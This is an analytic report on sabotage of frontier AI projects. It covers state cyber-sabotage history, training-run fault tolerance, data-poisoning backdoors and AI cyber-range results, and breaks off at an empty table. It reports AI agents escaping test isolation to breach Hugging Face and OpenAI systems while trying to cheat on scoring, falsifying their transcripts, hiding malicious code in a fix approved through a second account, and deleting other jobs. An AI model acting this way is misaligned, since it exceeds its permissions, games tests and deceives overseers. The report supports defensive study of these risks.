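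techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg, describes what may be the same episode. In that account a group guessed where Mythos was online, using information exposed in a breach of Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. One member also had access through contract work. Either way, an outsider got to a frontier model through a supplier, and Anthropic seems to have needed a tip to find out.

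Attackers can also tamper with a supplier's software. Much of the code that AI researchers use comes from libraries of shared code that anyone can build into a program. A specialist with experience of state hacking told Harris and Harris that several libraries used by leading AI developers had been compromised, some by foreign intelligence services and some by accident. The specialist did not say what the intruders did with their access, but attackers can use a compromised library for either theft or sabotage.

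A better-documented attempt to corrupt software came from an AI system. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with safeguards off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 offered a public software project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. The target was not an AI company and no state was behind the attempt, but an AI developer whose programs include such a library would still have been exposed.

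### The July 2026 break-in

In the best-documented intrusion into a frontier developer, the attackers were AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) rather than people. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards relaxed. The company meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

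METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

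At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The downloads amount to theft, though nobody had ordered the agents to make them.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Between July 13 and July 19, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI's models work. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. The agents used some zero-days and at least one flaw that had recently become public, which faster patching might have closed.

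OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage. The security team closed some of the openings and rebuilt the service, but the agents got back onto the internet the day the rebuild finished. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, almost ten weeks after the first unauthorized message.

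People and software detected pieces of the activity. The main problem was that the information did not reach the people who needed it, or they did not understand what it meant, and automated repair would not fix either failure.

The intrusion set OpenAI back, although nobody intended it to. While it investigated, the company quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its frontier training runs. On August 26, five weeks after disclosing its role, OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its Astra model, partly because of concerns about Astra's abilities. Five weeks is far short of the six months that Delaney requires for effective sabotage. But the delay came largely from OpenAI's decision to stop and check its systems, and the bluffing saboteur Delaney describes would rely on the same caution.

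The incident is weaker evidence about how hard it is for outsiders to break in. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, with reduced safeguards and a great deal of the company's computing power, whereas a foreign spy would have to get in first. But a spy would probably attract less attention than 1,200 agents sending 70,000 messages.

METR's investigation supports the account of the Hugging Face attack, but it excluded the later break-in at OpenAI itself, so the details of that break-in come from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR says the company removed nothing important without acknowledgment.

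Developers other than OpenAI have also lost control of agents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Meta has reported a similar problem. When Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, the study of how AI might attack the systems it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness.

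### Why successful covert operations are missing

A covert operation becomes public only if someone notices it and chooses to disclose it. If victims noticed one operation in five and disclosed half of those, ten operations would produce one public case. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the public cases probably involve the clumsier attackers. The two data center attacks that Harris and Harris heard about fit this pattern of limited disclosure, since neither they nor TIME could name the victims.

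Sabotage is probably harder to count than theft, because a company that loses a week to unexplained crashes may never suspect anyone. But the shortage of public cases could also mean that sabotage is still rare. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might copy what it needed from an American developer close to superintelligence and only then begin to sabotage it. If they are right, there would be many thefts and little sabotage before that point, even if China were already capable of sabotage.

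The record also overrepresents AI agents. OpenAI could give METR more than a thousand transcripts of what its agents did and why, whereas intelligence services leave nothing similar behind. The transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those METR evaluated.

An accident at Anthropic shows how subtle damage could go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's usual monitoring. The agent started several helpers, and one of them deleted many other jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this. The company discovered the deletion only because the jobs had disappeared, and it might not have noticed if the agent had slightly altered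 them instead.

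## What past sabotage by states has achieved

There is no detailed public record of a state trying to sabotage a frontier AI project. The closest comparison is Iran's uranium enrichment program, which was also expensive, secretive and state-protected. Other states have tried for about two decades to disrupt it with software, explosives and bombs.

### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software made by the United States and Israel, interfered with the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant used thousands of these fast-spinning cylinders, linked in groups of 164 called cascades, to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the kind that reactors and bombs need.

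The control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software in. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggested that employees unknowingly did so on a removable drive they had used with an infected personal computer. According to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a Dutch mole secretly installed it in the fall of 2007. Both accounts could be true, because Albright and colleagues were discussing a version from 2009. In either case, the attackers relied on a person to get past the air gap.

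Preparation took about two years. The attackers registered internet addresses for the operation in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush saw the results and approved the operation.

The attackers seem to have wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. An early version of Stuxnet interfered with only six of the 18 cascades in a module (a large block of cascades). A more destructive attack might have made the operators suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A later version changed the centrifuges' speed for less than an hour at a time, about four weeks apart, and suppressed the warnings. The security consultant Ralph Langner concluded that the attack was meant to proceed "slowly and incrementally". The attack stayed hidden for three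 years, until the software spread outside Natanz and crashed other computers.

### What Iran lost

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, when the plant had at most 8,692. This is the source of the often-cited figure of 11 percent:

1,000 ÷ 8,692 = 0.115, or about 11.5 percent.

Iran's centrifuges broke often even without sabotage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent could fail in a year, or about 870 in a plant of this size. Stuxnet therefore added perhaps a year's worth of normal breakage within a few months. Most of the visible disruption was in one module, where Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades and six were still out of use in August 2010.

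It is not even certain that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge failures. Albright and colleagues called it a reasonable explanation because settings in its code matched the normal speed of Iran's centrifuges, but they could not confirm that the plant had the equipment Stuxnet was written for. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the failures. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

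Meanwhile, the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the worst of the damage occurred, and stayed at the higher level for months. The operators may have kept it up by quickly replacing broken machines in the cascades that were still working. But the plant had become less efficient and needed more raw material for the same output.

Estimates of the delay differ partly because they measure different things.

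| Source | Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slayton (2017) | Iran's nuclear program | A setback of under three months |
| Albright's institute (2011) | Centrifuges, and the uranium stockpile | Slower expansion of the plant, but no delay to the stockpile |
| Lindsay | Rate of enrichment | A temporary slowdown at best |
| Barzashka (2013) | Enrichment program as a whole | No visible setback, and perhaps a net benefit to Iran |

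Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes furthest, suggesting that Stuxnet may have helped Iran's nuclear program rather than hindered it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* gives two of the reasons: the attack made Iran protect its plants more carefully, and the world believed that the program had suffered badly, which let Iran carry on quietly. But Iran's rising output does not rule out a delay, and Barzashka concedes that output might have risen faster without Stuxnet.

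The best argument that Stuxnet hurt more than this is that Iran may have been short of materials. Albright's institute said in a 2011 update, quoted by the Iran Times, that Iran might have enough to build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine failures. That left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more, so losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up a fifth to a half of the remaining material. If this limit existed, it did not hold Iran back for long. The Cato Institute reports that the number of working centrifuges kept growing until an interim agreement in November 2013, and that the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

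None of these estimates reaches the six months that Delaney requires for effective sabotage of an AI project. But they may miss some of the harm. Zero Day reports that Iranian engineers no longer trusted their computers and equipment after the discovery.

### From software to bombs

Later attacks on Natanz were more violent. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant. In April 2021 another explosion and a blackout damaged centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites in June 2025. By 2026 satellite images showed fresh bomb damage at the Parchin military complex, part of Iran's earlier weapons program.

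Cyber sabotage did not replace force, but it may have postponed it. The attackers wanted to buy time for negotiations, and nearly 18 years passed between the installation of Stuxnet and the 2025 bombing. A setback of under three months cannot explain that gap, so any larger contribution to the delay was probably political. Leaders who believed the sabotage was working had less reason to bomb, whether or not they were right. Nobody can show what they would have done without it.

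Russia's campaign against Ukraine followed a similar course. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) describes nearly a decade of hacking, covert warfare and political subversion that failed to turn Ukraine away from the West, after which Russia invaded.

These two histories complicate the advice to leave AI projects open to hacking so that rivals have less reason to bomb them. Natanz was open to hacking, but Iran's enemies bombed it anyway because they still feared the country's nuclear program.

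### Corrupted calculations

A lesser-known operation is closer to the sabotage of an AI project, because its target was a computation. *fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, analyzes malicious software of the same name from 2005, which made small, systematic changes to the results of high-precision calculations. The software also spread to other computers in the same facility, so anyone who repeated a calculation on a neighboring machine would probably get the same wrong answer. Checking the result on a truly separate system would have exposed the error.

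SentinelOne found several engineering programs that the attackers might have targeted but could not determine the sabotage's purpose. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed two targets, both programs that simulate explosions and collisions. The tampering started only when a simulation involved high explosives and a material compressed to densities that uranium reaches inside a nuclear weapon. Albright told Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran, though North Korea and possibly Syria were also conceivable.

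The attackers tailored fast16 to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something odd, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, which the attackers then corrupted too. If so, the victims lost time looking for the error in the wrong place. Albright thinks the false results could have looked normal, but Symantec's researchers think an expert might have spotted inconsistencies. How the engineers reacted is unknown, and any delay to a weapon is inferred from what fast16 could do.

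Sabotage can evidently stay out of public view for decades. More than 20 years passed between the creation of fast16 and its first public explanation. The name appeared in a leak of National Security Agency tools in 2017, and a SentinelOne researcher found a sample in 2019 but could not decipher it until he and a colleague used AI.

### Attacks on Ukraine's networks

Russia had much less need to hide its attacks on Ukraine once the war began. As the invasion started in February 2022, Russian hackers permanently disabled satellite modems on a network owned by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's army. Customers had to replace the modems. Maschmeyer estimates that the attack took over a year of intensive preparation. Early reports described a massive loss of communications, but Ukraine's security services later said that the troops had switched to other channels and that military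 operations were unaffected. The attack also cut off thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe.

An attack on the internet provider UKRTelecom the next month took far less time to prepare, about a month, and cut off more than 80 percent of its customers for almost 24 hours. The hackers used the login details of an employee in territory that Russia had occupied, so they did not need a software flaw. In December 2023 another attack disrupted phone service for millions of customers of the mobile operator Kyivstar. A Ukrainian intelligence official said that it destroyed "the core of the network" and that the hackers got in through someone inside the company.

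Sandworm, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group, benefited from practice in attacking Ukraine's power grid. It sabotaged the grid in 2015 and 2016, then attacked again in September 2022 after only two months of preparation, using what it had learned about the same kind of control equipment. Russian missiles were also hitting the grid at the time. Victor Zhora, who helped investigate as head of a Ukrainian cybersecurity agency, told Maschmeyer it was unclear whether the hackers or the missiles had caused the outage.

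Ukraine's defenders also had years of practice. Maschmeyer thinks their skill is probably the main reason Russian hacking did not do more damage. An AI project that nobody has seriously attacked would not have this advantage.

### Why the results were limited

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains such results by a trade-off among speed, intensity and control, all of which an attacker wants. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity depends on how badly each target is harmed and how many targets there are. Control applies to both the target system and the consequences of attacking it. An attacker has to find weaknesses that the system's owner missed and then avoid discovery, which takes time and caution. Improving one of the three therefore tends to worsen the others.

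| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Slow | Low to moderate | Good at Natanz, but the software spread elsewhere |
| Viasat | Slow | High | Poor, with damage across Europe |
| UKRTelecom | Fast | High, but brief | Good |
| Power grid, 2022 | Fast | Too small to measure | Good |

Stuxnet and the Viasat attack fit the theory well, but the UKRTelecom attack does not, because it was fast, intense and controlled. Maschmeyer replies that the hackers had an unusual opportunity because Russia had captured territory where an employee lived. The 2022 grid attack is less of a problem for the theory, because it relied on years of earlier work and may have achieved nothing.

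A theory that attributes its exceptions to special circumstances is hard to refute, but this one still indicates that an attacker needs an insider or long experience with the target to escape the trade-off. Healey (2022) rejects the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use, arguing that it ignores key factors. A slow and modest operation can be worthwhile if it supports a larger campaign. Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that the complexity of cyber weapons makes attack harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assume. In an event description from the Hertie School, he presents Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns.

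Lindsay also concluded that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. The cases fit this conclusion but cannot really test it, because in each of them a stronger state attacked a weaker one. The United States and China are much more evenly matched, and either could retaliate with sabotage of its own.

In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. The main expense was intelligence. To damage centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge in person rather than in writing. Breaking into an ordinary information network is much cheaper.

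High costs do not necessarily protect the target, though. Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at much more than they spent on Stuxnet. A government that feared a rival's AI could likewise decide that an expensive attack was worthwhile.

### From centrifuges to AI training

The expense that Slayton identifies would be smaller in an attack on AI training. An AI project keeps much of its knowledge in code, settings, records of past runs and messages between staff, all of which a spy who got into the network could read. A rival with its own frontier project would also know roughly how such projects work and could rehearse the attack on its own chips.

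Other differences favor the defender. MIRI argues that an attack on AI hardware would fall well short of destroying it all if even Stuxnet reached only 11 percent of the centrifuges. The chips may be in many places under different operators, who could cut the power when they noticed the attack. Interrupting a training run also does less lasting damage than breaking a centrifuge, because the run can resume from a checkpoint.

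However, the 11 percent figure is a poor guide to how much an attacker could destroy at most, because the attackers at Natanz kept the damage low to avoid discovery. A government that did not mind discovery might have done much more damage. The argument that varied hardware limits damage has better support. Iran bought parts from whichever smugglers could supply them, and Albright and colleagues thought that one module at Natanz might have escaped because it contained equipment that Stuxnet did not recognize. A data center with thousands of identical chips would not have this protection.

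The value of a delay also depends on the pace of the contest. Three months made little difference to a decades-long nuclear program, but Thiergart thinks weeks or even days could matter in a close race to automate AI research. The kind of sabotage that failed against Iran might therefore succeed against an AI project without doing any more damage.

MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, with players acting as the governments of the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Even unrestricted hacking or physical strikes never stopped AI development completely. The sample is small, and game designers have to decide in advance roughly how much damage an attack does, so these results illustrate the argument more than they support it. Still, the slower but continued progress resembles Iran's experience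 before the bombing.

### Cheaper labor for attackers

All these operations relied on scarce experts. One argument from 2026 is that AI agents will change this by running whole operations against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. States could then carry out more attacks, and criminal groups might gain skills that only the best intelligence agencies used to have.

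In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, that targeted about 30 organizations. AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The attackers were spying rather than sabotaging, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well agents could plan lasting damage.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives a reason to expect AI to have large and early effects on hacking. Hacking is entirely digital, so developers can train a model on it and quickly see whether the model succeeded. This applies better to break-ins than to covert sabotage, because an agent can find out at once whether it has entered a network but may need months to learn whether a subtle fault has slowed a rival down.

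The amount AI agents save on an operation depends on what share of its cost goes on work they can do. Suppose half the cost of an operation like Stuxnet goes on human spies, physical tests and getting someone into the building, and agents do everything else for free. The same budget would then pay for two operations instead of one. If the work that agents cannot do were only 5 percent of the cost, as it might be for a purely remote attack, the budget would pay for 20. These percentages are invented, but they show why cheap agents would probably multiply network attacks much more than operations that need a person on site. An air gap would then be more valuable than before, because attackers would still have to pay for the work that agents cannot do.

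More attacks would not necessarily mean more damage, because even a state with many cheap agents would have to consider retaliation, and more operations give the victim more chances to notice one. But agents could give an attacker the practice that took Sandworm years to acquire. RAND's estimate that the most capable states can run only a handful of top-grade operations a year also assumes human teams.

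Cheaper labor would help defenders too. Slayton found that skilled people, including the administrators who manage and protect computer systems, were the largest cost for both Iran and its attackers.

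## How training runs absorb faults and tampering

Large AI training runs break down several times a day even without sabotage. Developers have published how often this happens and how much time they lose, which gives a rough idea of how much delay a saboteur could cause. They recover within minutes from the faults they notice, but hidden faults can take days or weeks to find.

### Checkpoints and restarts

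A training run consists of many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. Usually every chip has to be working, so one broken chip can halt thousands of others.

To avoid starting over, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training. After a failure, it replaces the broken machine, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. A run that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes loses at most 30 minutes of finished work, plus the time it takes to restart.

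Some developers have reduced even this loss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 percent. It stores the backups on machines that are unlikely to fail together and keeps tested spare machines ready. It also monitors the run for signs of trouble, such as a job that has stopped making progress. ByteDance's engineers keep changing the training code during a run, and any change could introduce a mistake or, in principle, something malicious. If a new version seems to be at fault, the system can go back to the old one.

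### Failure rates in large runs

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is the usual reference point. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. The run used 16,384 chips and failed about once every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance. About 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Even if the unexpected interruptions caused all the lost time, each cost less than 19 minutes on average:

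10 percent of 54 days ÷ 419 = 7,776 minutes ÷ 419 = 18.6 minutes.

Newer runs have mostly done as well or better. The table adds ByteDance's figures from Wan and colleagues, Google's from the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Meta's from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues' *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
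| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | No figure for this run | Up to 97% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every chip | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarting only the affected part | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

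The percentages are not strictly comparable. Google's figure covers all the time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or rollbacks, so about 89 percent of the total time went into new work.

The last two rows show that a bigger run can be less resilient. With 100,000 chips, restarting everything takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore train several copies of the model in parallel and restart only the copy with the broken chip while the others keep training, which reduces the stoppage to three minutes.

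Quick recovery would also limit the damage from sabotage that makes chips fail more often. If a saboteur doubled the failure rate at this scale, to one failure every nine minutes, a project that took ten minutes to restart everything would make no progress. A project that recovered in three minutes could still train for six of every nine minutes.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A chip can also produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because the chips combine their results at every step, one wrong number can spread through the whole model.

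These errors are rare on any one chip but occur regularly in a large run. Google expected one to affect its training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours of training at ByteDance. For a run on 10,000 chips, that is about one every eight days, close to Google's estimate.

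Finding a faulty chip can take much longer than replacing it. In Meta's training job on 32,000 chips, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring numbers out of the model's 2 trillion suddenly became enormous.

The less often a defective chip errs, the harder it is to find. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective chips from ByteDance's clusters and estimated how much computing power it takes to trace such chips by repeating the work that went wrong. The search uses about 0.03 percent of the computing power of a full training run if the chip errs every time, but almost three full runs' worth if it errs once in 10,000 attempts. In the latter case, ten or more checkpoints may be corrupt before anyone notices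 a problem.

Better methods have made the search for faulty chips much faster. Google now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Google usually identified the faulty chips within a few minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. Its newest training chips also recheck a random sample of their own calculations when idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has exposed defective chips that every other test had missed. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.

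### Whether anyone would notice covert sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that hackers could quietly degrade a rival's training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They argue that training runs are "non-deterministic and their outcomes are difficult to predict even without ...", which would help hide many cyberattacks. A non-deterministic run comes out slightly differently when repeated from the same starting point, for example because the chips add up their results in a different order.

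MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to the last good checkpoint, so sabotage during training would at most erase some of their progress. It concedes that they might not notice the damage immediately.

Experience with silent hardware errors partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found caused a visible failure. The usual warning sign is a jump in the loss, a running measure of the model's mistakes, but the loss also fluctuates in healthy runs and can hide real corruption. When engineers see something odd, they tend to blame the software. Zheng and colleagues say that ByteDance's engineers often wasted weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist. Engineers could also make the opposite mistake. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a rare software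 bug caused silent errors in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run and took extensive work to find.

However, developers can remove much of the randomness. Zheng and colleagues made ByteDance's training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same result, and measured no loss of speed. Any difference between two repeats then points to a fault. Lei and colleagues' continuous checks slowed training by only 0.86 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues' first reason, that runs are non-deterministic, therefore depends on a practice that developers can change.

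Their second reason, that outcomes are hard to predict, is more durable. Repeating a calculation on several machines exposes one that gives a different result, but if someone has altered the code or the data, every machine will give the same wrong result. The fast16 software exploited a similar weakness by spreading to neighboring computers. A saboteur, unlike a defective chip, would also try to avoid detection. These error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often developers would miss deliberate damage.

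Still, covert damage has to be fairly large to matter. Suppose better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, sabotage would have to waste about 40 percent of a run's computing power to leave the model six months behind:

1 − 2^(−6/8) = 0.41.

The true figure is probably higher, because developers also add chips over time. A team that tracks its model closely would probably notice a loss of that size, though perhaps not until late in the run.

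### How detection time sets the delay

A simple calculation shows why it matters when the team notices. Suppose a run needs T days of productive work and incidents happen at a rate of r per day. Each incident undoes L days of work, because the team must go back to a checkpoint from before the damage, and then takes R days to repair. If the run takes D days in total, it has rD incidents, so

D = T + rD(L + R), which gives D = T ÷ (1 − r(L + R)).

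The table uses invented numbers: a 90-day run, one incident every 30 days and two days of repair each time.

| Days of work undone per incident | Total length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 10 days |
| 3 | 108 days | 18 days |
| 10 | 150 days | 60 days |
| 18 | 270 days | 180 days |
| 20 | About 338 days | About 248 days |
| 28 | Never finishes | No limit |

If each incident undoes 20 days of work instead of 3, it adds about four times as much time to the run, but the total delay is almost 14 times as long because a longer run also suffers more incidents. The delay reaches Delaney's threshold of six months when each incident undoes about 18 days of work.

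The saboteur would have to succeed about nine times to cause a six-month delay. A project that fixed the vulnerability after the first attack would lose only 20 days. Even if nobody noticed the damage until the run was over, one attack would delay the project by two days of repair plus the 90 days of a new run. A single act of sabotage therefore cannot delay a 90-day run by six months as long as the owner can find the cause and start again.

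Rolling back also requires an intact checkpoint from before the damage. If the damage began 18 days ago, yesterday's checkpoint is useless. A project that has deleted its older checkpoints, or kept them where the attacker could reach them, must start from the beginning. Checkpoints often take up terabytes, but storing some of them offline for months should cost far less than repeating the run.

Repair time can matter as much as detection time. Two days is a realistic repair time for a broken machine but optimistic after an attack, when the owner may want to inspect everything before continuing. OpenAI was still pausing some of its work five weeks after disclosing its part in the July 2026 break-in. If every monthly incident led to a five-week pause, the run would never finish, however quickly the team detected the tampering.

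### Poisoned training data

Restoring a checkpoint does not help if the fault is in the training data, because the model will learn the same thing again when the run resumes. Poisoning means adding material to the data so the model learns something harmful. The result may be a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest,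 and the poison made up only 0.00016 percent of its data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would be impractical for the largest models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed the request, and the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

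These results don't show that 250 documents could cripple a frontier model. The largest model the team trained from scratch had less than a hundredth as many parameters as the 2-trillion-parameter model in Meta's recent work. Producing gibberish or switching languages is also much simpler than the behavior a state would want, such as doing poor research only on certain topics, which might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic fine-tuning, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

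The finding undermines the idea that size protects a model. A project would have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, and five months later Thiergart and colleagues still called reliable detection an open research problem. Ordinary tests of the finished model can also miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### Distrust of a finished model

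A suspected backdoor can set a project back indefinitely, whereas a single delay sets it back by at most about the length of the training run. An owner who loses a month knows what was lost, but one who suspects a backdoor may not know whether anything is wrong, when it began or which checkpoint is clean. If the owner can't find the source, training a new model doesn't settle the matter, because the new model may have the same fault.

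How much an owner's distrust of a model matters depends on the model's intended use. If it writes ordinary software, people can test the results and catch many of its mistakes. But a military that relied on it in a crisis might discover a backdoor only when an enemy used it, and a model that designs its own successors might pass any fault on to them. The owner might reasonably keep a suspect model out of both kinds of work, so a false claim of sabotage, the bluff Delaney describes, could work.

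Good records would weaken the bluff. An owner who had kept the data, code and checkpoints from a deterministic run could repeat parts of it on separate, trusted machines and compare the results exactly. A match would rule out tampering with the calculations in those parts. Someone would still have to check the data and code, since a match would not show that they were clean to begin with.

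## Controlled tests of AI that attacks networks and repairs code

An outsider usually has to get into a project's network before tampering with a training run. Researchers test how well AI can break in by having models attack simulated networks, and they test how well it can repair code by giving models faulty programs to fix. By late 2026, the best models could take over a carefully secured simulated network every time, without human help. The best published repair scores ranged from 59 to 71 percent of flaws correctly fixed. The results are hard to compare because the attack tests involve whole networks and newer models, while the repair tests mostly involve single flaws in open-source programs.

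### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI says that in the early ranges, experts arranged vulnerabilities into a chain and the model started with access to the network.

No model completed one of these ranges until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had weak security and nobody defending it, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

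OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (quoted in Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower includes computers that control physical equipment, and data centers rely on similar computers for power and cooling.

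AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

Each model had to gain administrative control of the network's research section, which was separate from the corporate and management sections. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only this objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the three models succeeded in every run they finished.

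| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
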